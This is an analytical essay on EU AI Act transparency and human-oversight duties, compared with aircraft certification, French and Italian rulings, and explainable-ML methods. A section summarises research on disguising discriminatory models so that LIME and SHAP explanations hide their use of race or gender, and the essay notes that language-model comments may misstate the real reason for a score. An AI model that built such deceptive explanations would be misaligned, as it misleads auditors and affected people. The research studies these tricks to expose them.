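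A provider that breaches its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*. The limit is the lower figure for small and medium-sized companies and, since July, for somewhat larger companies called small mid-caps. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000, and a group with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. Breaches of Article 26 carry the same maximum. Article 99's list doesn't include Articles 4 and 86, so each member state sets its own penalties for breaching them.

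The amendment puts most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models under the exclusive supervision of the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office can fine these companies for breaching any applicable provision, including those missing from the list. An AI company that screened its own job applicants with its own model could therefore face a European fine for a poor explanation under Article 86, whereas a supermarket that bought a similar tool would face any penalty its national law provides.

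In either case, the authority has to prove that the transparency was insufficient, which will be hard if the provider has documented a plausible method and there is no agreed measure of transparency.

### The draft standards on transparency and oversight

Harmonised standards are supposed to define how much transparency is sufficient. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists transparency and human oversight among the subjects on which it has requested standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A provider will need several standards at once, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) describes a technical report meant to explain how they fit together.

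The draft text on comprehensibility has already been reorganized more than once. *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, an entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), describes a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, with a comment period that closed in November 2024. By March 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), a separate Part 3 combined transparency with oversight. Transparency is now covered by prEN 18229-2 and human oversight by prEN 18229-3. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists both drafts as under development, while the standard on quality management has already been published.

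Only the oversight draft has a public timetable. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, gives the draft's publication date as 7 August 2026 and the end of the public enquiry as 7 October. Copies cost €105.20 or more.

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency draft as a cross-sector document containing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market. StandICT.eu describes the oversight draft in almost the same words. A document for every sector will probably prescribe a procedure rather than a numerical pass mark. For example, it might require the provider to identify the overseers, work out what they need to know and record how the design provides it. An inspector can check whether the provider followed the procedure, but following it does not guarantee that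 anyone understands the system.

Because the drafts are mainly for providers, they will also do little to define the "necessary competence" that deployers owe under Article 26.

DIN's table of contents for the oversight draft lists a section on "verbal forms" in the introduction. In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. If the final text states that providers "should" test the system with real overseers, a provider could skip the test and still claim to have followed the standard.

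To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced in October 2025 that they will skip the formal vote on a draft that passes its enquiry and deal with the comments in the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. Objections to the current draft, such as a trade union's request in September for compulsory tests with overseers, might therefore lead to no change until a second edition. The Commission still has to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

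Apart from the standards, the Commission has to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and, since the amendment, on Article 26. It has already adopted the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, but these interpret Article 50, not Article 13. Article 50 covers matters such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a small software company builds a recruitment tool on a language model licensed from a large laboratory. An employer uses it for a vacancy with 800 applicants. The tool gives each application a score from 0 to 100 and a two-sentence comment, and a recruiter reads the 40 highest-scoring applications. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts systems that rank job applicants with chatbots that answer employees' general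 questions. Ranking applicants falls under Annex III of the Act.

The provider must first state how accurate the tool is. Schnurr points out that hiring has no clear ground truth, because people disagree on who the right candidate is. The provider could report that the tool agrees with experienced recruiters 85% of the time, but a tool that had copied their prejudices would do equally well. It could also report how much a score changes when someone resubmits the same application or alters only the applicant's name. Those figures are easier to defend and probably more useful to the employer, though they do not show that the tool ranks the best applicants first.

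One applicant scores 71, and the accompanying comment says she has little experience leading teams. That may not be the reason for her score, since a language model can write a plausible comment whatever produced the score, but the recruiter will naturally assume it is. On the documentation reading of Article 13, the provider could comply by explaining what the score is for and warning that the comment may not give the real reason for it. On the demanding reading, the screen would have to show what actually lowered the score, which is much harder to build.

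Appropriate use depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines. If the instructions say that the score only suggests an order in which to read applications, a recruiter can use it appropriately without knowing what produced it. An employer that rejects 760 people without reading their applications is then departing from the instructions and may be in breach of Article 26. A provider can therefore reduce its own duty by describing a cautious use that few busy customers will follow. The Act limits this somewhat, because its definition of intended purpose also covers the provider's advertising.

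The recruiter's power under Article 14 to override the tool is also weaker than it looks, because she can easily reject an applicant with a high score but must first find a good applicant with a low one. Suppose 15 of the 760 unread applicants deserved an interview. If she read 40 of those applications at random, she would have about a 56% chance of finding at least one of the 15. Reading a random sample in every recruitment round would gradually show the employer what the tool tends to miss. Article 14 does not specifically require such sampling, but a provider could include it among the oversight measures in the instructions.

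Under Article 26, the employer must be able to show that the recruiter has the necessary competence. IAPP reports that companies tend to assume an organisational chart is enough proof. A chart shows who is responsible for oversight, but not whether the recruiter knows what a score of 71 means.

Suppose a rejected job applicant asks for an explanation under Article 86. The employer could truthfully reply that software ranked her 312th and that the recruiter read only the first 40 applications. This explains the role of the AI system, but it is unclear whether the "main elements of the decision" are just the score and the cut-off or also include the reasons for the score. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, which a rank alone hardly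 does.

Article 86 may not apply to the applicant, because it covers only what other EU law does not already provide. Since nobody read her application, she could probably rely on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme, argues that Article 86 "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right and may have limited practical impact. Article 86 adds most when a recruiter has read the application and used the score as one consideration among several, though the recruiter then also has her own reasons to give.

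An employer without a budget for specialized software might ask a general-purpose assistant to rank job applications instead. The employer could then become the assistant's provider under Article 25, because it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose, and would have to carry out the conformity assessment and supply the instructions for use. The company that made the assistant would normally have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. In that case, the employer would be responsible for the transparency of a model it knows almost nothing about.

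A recruitment tool on sale before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption may not last long for tools built on language models, because providers regularly replace the underlying model. A new model can rank the same applicants differently, so it ought to count as a significant change, but the amendment does not specify whether it does.

### The five questions

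| Article | Who must understand? | What? | How well? | When? | What proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Staff and others who operate AI systems for the company | AI systems and their risks in general | No specific level | Not stated | The measures the company took |
| 13 | The deployer | The output, and the system's capabilities and limits | "Sufficiently" to use the output appropriately | From first use | The instructions and the provider's technical documentation |
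| 14 | The people who oversee the system | Its capacities and limitations, and its output | "Properly" and "correctly", as far as proportionate | While the system is in use | The conformity assessment, usually the provider's own |
| 26 | The same people | Whatever their oversight requires | With the "necessary competence" | Whenever they oversee the system | The deployer's records of appointments and training |
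| 86 | The affected person | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | From a "clear and meaningful" explanation | After the decision, with no stated deadline | The explanation itself |

An inspector could check an operator's understanding most directly by questioning her. The amendment allows AI Office officials to question staff during an inspection and record their answers. But the Office supervises deployers only if they are also the system's provider or belong to the same group as the provider. It could question a recruiter at a laboratory that screens applicants with its own model, but the recruiter with 800 applications would fall under a national authority.

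## Operator understanding in aircraft certification and public administration

Aviation authorities can watch operators use a system before it enters service, which authorities under the AI Act will rarely do. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the authority has approved its design, and approval depends partly on whether pilots can understand the cockpit equipment. Courts in France and Italy have recognised a related duty for public bodies to be able to explain how an algorithm treated the person concerned.

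### What pilots must be able to predict

Section 25.1302 of Title 14 of the US federal regulations covers equipment that airline pilots use from their seats. eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* requires the equipment's "operationally-relevant behavior" to be "predictable and unambiguous", and its design must let the crew intervene in a manner appropriate to the task. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the same wording in 2007, as its *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* shows. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed in 2013.

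The FAA's advisory circular *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) interprets the phrase to mean that a qualified crew "can know what the system is doing and why". For example, a pilot should be able to see that the autopilot is descending because she selected a lower altitude, but she doesn't need to know the computer code or the equations that move the elevator. The circular also recommends that displays show what an automated system is trying to do and what it will do next.

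Equipment can be predictable to its engineers and still ambiguous to the crew. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots had probably entered a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same setting meant 3,300 feet per minute. At 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 800 feet per minute. Anyone who knew which mode was active could have predicted the rate of descent. The FAA's circular uses the same pair of settings as an example of what a crew must clearly understand.

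### How a manufacturer shows compliance

The manufacturer first lists what the pilots have to do with each piece of equipment. It then rates each feature by how new and complex it is and how closely it interacts with other systems. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which features need extra scrutiny and what evidence the FAA will accept.

A statement of similarity may be enough evidence for a cursor control that is identical to one on an approved aircraft. For a novel way of managing displays, the FAA asks for simulator or flight trials of typical situations and does not accept analysis alone. Manufacturers should also test whether pilots understand and remember new symbols.

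The FAA distinguishes evaluations from tests. The manufacturer runs an evaluation itself, perhaps in a mock-up, and sends the FAA a report. A test uses equipment that matches the final design, and a certifying official is present. Medical device manufacturers also observe users in usability tests, but they run these tests themselves and report the results.

Neither the FAA nor EASA sets a numerical pass mark. The FAA acknowledges that no validated method can reliably predict how likely crew errors are, and EASA acknowledges that showing compliance often involves "a great deal of interpretation". The rule is effective because the manufacturer has to show compliance and the FAA can refuse the certificate. But the FAA delegates many findings of compliance to the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the FAA's behalf.

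### Whether the rule applied to the 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software in the flight control computer of Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up at steep angles, and MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. It acted without a command from the pilots, and its original version relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air.

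Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights the sensor's reading was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The FAA commissioned a review by experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR). JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that section 25.1302 was "only partially applied" to the aircraft. Boeing had applied for certification on 30 June 2012, before the FAA published the rule in May 2013. A new version of an approved aircraft must generally meet the rules in force on the date of application, although the manufacturer may choose to meet later ones. The aircraft's certification data sheet nevertheless listed section 25.1302 without exceptions, which suggested that it covered the whole aircraft.

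It seems to have made no practical difference for MCAS. According to JATR, nobody flagged the software as needing extra human factors scrutiny, so nobody designed human factors tests for it. The draft crew manual described MCAS, but the final manual did not. The FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of the function.

Even full application might not have been enough, because the FAA's circular excludes systems that "run automatically", such as engine controls and yaw dampers (which steady the aircraft's tail), from the requirement of predictable behaviour. Boeing could have argued that MCAS was such a system. JATR does not report that anyone did, and there is a good answer to the argument. Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to counter a malfunction, and under the same circular, equipment must be designed for intervention if the crew's procedures depend on it. Pilots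 who had never heard of MCAS could hardly know what it was doing and why.

The review process also left out the sensor that determined when MCAS would act. The process covered changes to the older 737 and the areas those changes affected, but the sensor was unchanged and MCAS did not affect it. JATR recommended that reviewers also examine anything that affects a change.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would immediately trim the aircraft to relieve heavy control forces, an assumption that FAA guidance allowed, but the crews' actions on the accident flights did not match it. Boeing had relied on a prediction of what pilots would do instead of evidence that they understood what was happening. In *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), the manufacturers' association GAMA acknowledges that there was still no guidance on validating such assumptions from a human factors perspective,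 and recommends that the industry develop a method.

The FAA could refuse approval, but it knew too little about MCAS to use that power. JATR found that the agency had delegated a high proportion of its findings to Boeing, had very few human factors experts on its certification staff, and could not independently assess Boeing's proposals for certifying MCAS. JATR also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

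When the FAA reviewed the aircraft for its return to service, it listed safety issues including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once per event and never exceeds what a pilot can counter with the control column. These software changes made it less dangerous for a pilot to misunderstand MCAS, but only the training that pilots also received made a misunderstanding less likely.

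Congress reformed aircraft certification in December 2020. GAMA quotes a provision that requires manufacturers modifying an approved airliner to assess significant changes using "realistic pilot response times". The wording of section 25.1302 has not changed since 2013.

### From autopilot modes to machine learning

Engineers normally write a requirement for each function of aircraft software, then trace the requirement to code and test it. That method does not work for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from its training data. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) calls requirements-driven certification "unsuitable" for such systems. Under EASA's proposed replacement, "learning assurance", the developer provides evidence about the data and the training process. The developer must also define an operational design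 domain, the set of conditions in which the system should work.

EASA's concept papers distinguish explainability for developers, authorities and accident investigators from operational explainability, which is for the people using the system and which EASA treats as part of human factors. In a paper for a September conference, EASA wrote that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context" and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

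Suppose a neural network uses a camera in the aircraft's nose to locate the runway. An investigator may want to know which features of the image the network responded to. A pilot two minutes from landing is helped more by a box drawn around the supposed runway, because she can quickly check its position by looking out of the window, even though the box does not explain the network's computation.

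A pilot also needs to know when to stop trusting a neural network. If its design domain is daylight with at least five kilometres of visibility, she can tell whether the aircraft is inside it. But she can't judge how closely the scene resembles the training images, so if that is the real limit, the system has to detect the problem and warn her. Under Section 25.1302, pilots should be able to predict what a system will do in each mode, but with a learned system they may have to settle for predicting where it is reliable.

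The explanation an operator needs also depends on how much the system does. EASA distinguishes AI that assists a human (Level 1), AI that makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight (Level 2), and advanced automation with little or no real-time human intervention (Level 3). A pilot can ignore a misplaced box at Level 1. At Level 2 she may have to stop an action already under way, so an explanation has to reach her sooner. The latest concept paper, which EASA opened for comment in June, extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. At Level 3, fewer operators will be able to act on an explanation in time.

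These proposals are not yet binding. The AI Act requires the EU to take its high-risk requirements into account in aviation rules, rather than applying them to aircraft directly. EASA therefore published proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the aim is AI that is "technically reliable and operationally understandable". A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to connect this general framework to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

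### Mastering the algorithm in France

In decision 2018-765 DC in June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a data protection law before it took effect. The law gave public authorities more scope to make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone, but required them to master the algorithm and its development well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm was applied to their case.

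The Council upheld these provisions because of safeguards like this one. It also concluded that an individual decision may not be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The same applies if the authority cannot disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret.

When a city allocates nursery places with a points formula based on income, siblings and working hours, an official can explain any refusal by adding up the points. If the city switches to a neural network that retrains itself every night, the Council's decision bars it from refusing places based solely on the network's output.

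A network that the city trains once and then freezes is a harder case. The specific prohibition does not seem to cover it, because it does not revise its own rules. But the city must still explain in detail how the network treated each family, and may be unable to. A third version retrains weekly, and an official approves each update after checking that overall accuracy has not fallen. This check is a form of validation, but the official would not know which families the update had moved down the list. The Council did not specify how thorough the validation must be.

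The city could also avoid the "sole basis" rule by having an employee confirm each refusal, although the GDPR's rules on automated decisions might still apply, as they do to some credit scores. A simpler French rule is easier to enforce. Since July 2020, a fully automated administrative decision has been void if it does not state that an algorithm was involved.

### Annulment in Italy

In April 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, decided a dispute over the education ministry's use of software to assign teachers to posts (judgment 2270). The ministry had used the software after a 2015 school reform to place thousands of newly recruited teachers across the country. Some ended up far from home, in posts they had not requested, while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted.

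The court accepted that a public body may use an algorithm for such a task, but held that the algorithm must be "knowable". People must be able to find out who made it, how they developed it, how it decides, what priorities it follows and which data it uses. The authority has to translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can check the result. Nobody could understand how the software had assigned the posts, and the court treated that defect as enough on its own to invalidate the procedure, so the teachers did not have to find the error in the program.

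In December 2019 (judgment 8472), in a case about teacher transfers, the court added that a human must be able to check, confirm or reject the automated decision, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. It also held that a supplier's claim of confidentiality does not override the duty, because a company that provides software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. The court repeated this reasoning in another transfer case in February 2020.

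Courts elsewhere have sometimes ordered disclosure instead. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court gave the transparency foundation Civio access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for discounted electricity. The ruling lets outside experts look for mistakes but does not require the officials who rely on BOSCO to understand it.

### What an authority or a court can refuse

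| Question | Section 25.1302 | French decision | Italian judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must understand? | Qualified pilots trained on the equipment | The public authority, and through it the person concerned | The public authority, the citizen and the judge |
| What? | What the equipment is doing and will do, and why | How the algorithm handled one person's case | The algorithm's makers, method, priorities and data |
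| How well? | Well enough to do their tasks safely and intervene | "In detail" and in an intelligible form | Well enough to check the result against the law |
| When? | During flight | Whenever the authority has to explain a decision | When someone challenges the decision |
| What proof? | Analyses, trials with pilots, and tests that the FAA accepts | The authority's explanation | The authority's account, which a court reviews |

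In both fields, the organisation that wants to use the system bears the risk if it cannot explain it. A manufacturer without convincing evidence should not get a certificate, and an Italian ministry that cannot provide an explanation can have its decision annulled. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the authority that wants to impose a fine bears the burden of proof.

Certification takes place before anyone gets hurt, but it works only if the authority knows what to ask. A court can annul a decision only if someone affected by it suspects a mistake and can afford to sue. Like the refused bank customers in Germany, the Italian teachers had reason to suspect a mistake, because they could compare their postings with those of lower-ranked colleagues. Annulment also sends the matter back to the authority, which may reach the same result with a better explanation.

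Pilots are also unusual operators. They train on a particular type of aircraft and take regular simulator checks, and the manufacturer may assume this training when it shows compliance. A recruiter's training may be much shorter, such as an hour's introduction to a tool that ranks candidates. Changes to an aircraft's design also need approval, while the language model behind the recruiter's tool may change several times a year. As with weapons software, each update weakens the evidence from earlier trials.

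The Italian test is harder still to transfer to learned systems, because it assumes a legal rule behind the formula. Suppose a program fills the existing vacancies in order of rank and then fills newly created posts from the remaining candidates. The teacher ranked 10th may be sent to Milan because Naples is full, and the teacher ranked 500th may then get a new post in Naples. This looks arbitrary, but once an official explains the two rounds, a judge can work out both postings by hand and decide whether the procedure was lawful. If the ministry had instead trained a neural network on past placements, the official might list the factors that mattered most, but the judge could not work out either posting from that list.

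## Faithful explanations of predictive models

Software can generate a list of factors to explain any model's decision, including a neural network's, but the list may be inaccurate. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what caused the output. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) divide this into three criteria: the explanation should include only inputs that influenced the output, omit none that did, and cover the model's whole rationale.

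Most current duties apply to models that turn a fixed set of inputs into a score or a label. These include scorecards, tree ensembles (which combine the outputs of many decision trees), and image classifiers (which label a photograph or scan).

### How a plausible explanation can be false

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted its own simple model to the tool's scores. Including race helped the model match the scores, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race.

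The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this conclusion was a mistake. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A model that uses race can therefore reproduce the scores of a model that doesn't, and COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations.

The same correlations can hide which inputs a model uses. If a lender's model uses the postcode, an explanation that mentions only income and rent may still match the model's scores closely, because all three tend to vary together. That explanation would score highly on a measure such as ISO/IEC's "behavioural accuracy", which compares outcomes.

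### Models that people can read

A scorecard's explanation is faithful because it is the model's own calculation. The same is true of short decision trees and of rule lists, which apply a few if-then rules in order.

Additive models are more flexible. They have the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each fᵢ is a curve that the training procedure fits to one input. To explain an applicant's score, a loan officer reads the height of each curve at the applicant's values and adds up the heights. Some versions include terms for pairs of inputs, which people can view as heatmaps.

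Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, using only age and the number of past crimes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, which people type in by hand. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

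Rudin also notes that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves. Some may not know that the score leaves it out, but they could see the omission at once if the model were a list of three rules.

However, a readable model isn't necessarily easy to understand. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) finds that popular additive models with pair terms often learn shapes too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know about the subject. Several versions of an additive model can be about equally accurate (*Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, 2025), so developers could pick the smoothest.

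Interpretable models are harder to build for images because a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a points table wouldn't work for a chest X-ray. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into these models without losing accuracy.

### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly for tables of meaningful data such as loan files. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

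Later work partly supports her. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated a new generation of additive models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe that evaluation as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between performance and interpretability. An older comparison, cited in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, though the remaining gap could matter a great deal in a sepsis alert.

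The best evidence that interpretable models are less accurate comes from open competitions. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, the 14 highest-rated entries were all neural networks or boosted trees, a kind of tree ensemble. Some of the networks were "foundation models", previously trained on many other tables. The field has grown quickly since, and *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) compares its own model with twelve other foundation models. Rudin's comparisons predate all of these models.

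TabArena's ratings exaggerate the practical difference, though. They use the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of comparisons. A model that was slightly better on every dataset would have a very high rating, even though a bank would hardly notice the improvement.

How much accuracy a readable model loses also depends on the data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many inputs, but remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. Boosted additive models and automatically discovered formulas were best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at yes-or-no classification, the task lenders and recruiters mostly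 need.

A law that required one type of readable model would therefore often require the wrong one. It would make more sense to require providers to try several types and report how much accuracy each would lose. The loss will probably be small for loan applications, but for medical images it could be large enough to harm patients.

### Surrogates, Shapley values and counterfactuals

A provider that uses a black-box model can apply a post-hoc method, which explains an output after the model has produced it. Most of these methods only require running the model on new inputs, so they work on almost any model.

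A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the black box near one case. The best-known method is LIME. To explain a refusal, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs the black box on each. It then fits a linear model g to the results by minimising

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g),

where f is the black box, x′ is an altered copy and π(x′) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Ω(g) is a penalty for using many inputs, which keeps the explanation short. The weights in g are the explanation. Because LIME alters the copies at random, running it twice can give different answers.

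Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In this case the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and an average score. The method adds the applicant's values one at a time, notes how much the score changes at each step, and averages the changes over every possible order. For input j out of n, the result is

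φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. In the common version, v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values drawn from the data. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so SHAP, the usual software for this method, often estimates the sum from a sample.

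Shapley values always add up to the difference between a model's prediction and its average prediction. For a scorecard, they equal the shortfalls from the average that Regulation B's methods calculate, and for any additive model they exactly match the model's curve for each input. They become harder to interpret when inputs interact.

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that gets a different result, such as "you would have got the loan with $10,000 more in your account". The EU's Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Software finds such a case by searching for a small change that reverses the decision.

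### Two inputs that share ten points

Suppose an alarm adds 10 points to a patient's score if she has both a fever and low blood pressure, and nothing otherwise. This patient has both. For simplicity, the baseline is a patient with neither.

If the method adds the fever first, the score stays at 0, then rises to 10 when it adds the low blood pressure. In the other order, adding the fever raises the score from 0 to 10. The Shapley value of the fever is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, and the value of the low blood pressure is also 5.

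A nurse who sees "fever: 5, low blood pressure: 5" will naturally expect the score to fall to 5 if the fever goes away. It will fall to 0. Two quite different alarms would have given her the same explanation:

| How the alarm works | Score with both signs | Shapley values | Score once the fever has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs both signs | 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 |
| Each sign adds 5 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 5 |
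| Either sign is enough | 10 | 5 and 5 | 10 |

A different baseline changes the numbers but doesn't solve the problem. If each sign occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other, the values for the first alarm are 3.75 each, and the nurse still cannot tell that losing one sign would remove all 10 points.

The Shapley values are correct by their own definition, and both signs affected the score. The explanation is fully faithful by the first two parts of Sovrano and colleagues' definition. It misleads the nurse only when she uses it to predict what the alarm will do next, which operators often need to know.

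A counterfactual such as "Without the fever, the score would be 0" would work better here, because it is true and anyone can check it by running the model.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

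Krishna and colleagues then applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants using seven inputs. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset that described 1,000 German loan applicants using 20 inputs, and more still on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position.

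For photographs, how well the methods agreed depended on the size of the pieces they scored. LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions of a picture, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two methods that scored single pixels showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. One may measure how the output responds to a tiny change, and another how this case differs from the average. But someone still has to choose which method selects the reasons for a refusal letter. In a separate online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses indicated that practitioners either resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

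The choice of method therefore gives a lender room to pick convenient reasons, just as the choice of average does under Regulation B.

### Models built to deceive

A dishonest provider can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that decided cases purely by race or gender, and disguised them so that the explanations would attribute the decisions to something harmless. They used data on 6,172 defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants.

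The disguise almost always fooled LIME, which ranked a harmless input first in its explanation for every test case in two of the datasets and for 91% of cases in the third. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. The simplest disguise worked in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, but a more elaborate version worked in only about 70% of cases on the two datasets where it was tested. Disguising a model from SHAP also changed some of its real decisions, so it matched the original model in only 75% to 91% of cases.

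The experiment doesn't show that any company has done this, but it does show that an explanation revealing no problem is poor evidence that the model has none when the provider has a reason to hide something. An inspector would have found the problem in the German loan model by comparing its decisions for men and women, without using an explanation method.

### What an attribution cannot prove

Even an honest provider runs into mathematical limits. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, considered someone who sees only an attribution and has to decide between two claims about the model, for example that raising an applicant's income would raise or lower the score. They proved that for methods such as SHAP,

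specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of accepting the second claim when it is true, and specificity is the worst-case probability of keeping the first claim when it is true. Flipping a coin gives 50% on each, which meets the bound exactly, so the attribution does not guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof extends the idea behind the table of alarms. Shapley values depend partly on how the model treats people who are very different from the applicant. For any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant's data, one can construct a model that has both, so someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell how the model behaves near that data.

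This is a worst-case result for models about as flexible as neural networks, and it doesn't apply to scorecards. Real models might not be the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions showed which way to change an input, and whether the model was sensitive to that input. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other simple local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

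Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. In their example, a tester checks whether changing ten inputs by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs of the model detect this more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how sharply the output can change. Those runs would take less than four minutes at the speed TabArena measured for its top-rated neural network.

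Banks often use decision trees instead of neural networks, and newer work covers trees too. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if the models that fit both the explanation and a given output form a less complex set than the models that fit the output alone. By this test, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about shallow ones. Counterfactuals are uninformative about models whose output can change arbitrarily fast.

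The explanation becomes informative if the provider adds a guarantee, for example that the explanation also holds for similar applicants. Günther and colleagues find it "hard to imagine" that current methods would be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act without such a guarantee.

### A ranking for the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues were more optimistic in an April 2026 study. They rated ten post-hoc methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. A legal expert on the team decided which properties each article of the AI Act requires, and a formula combined the ratings with these requirements into a score between 0 and 1. SHAP scored highest for every provision they examined, with 0.80 for Article 86, 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for the technical documentation. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings on individual properties.

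The decimals make the ratings look much more precise than they are. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature. They didn't run the methods on any model. They warn that the ratings only compare these ten methods and do not prove compliance.

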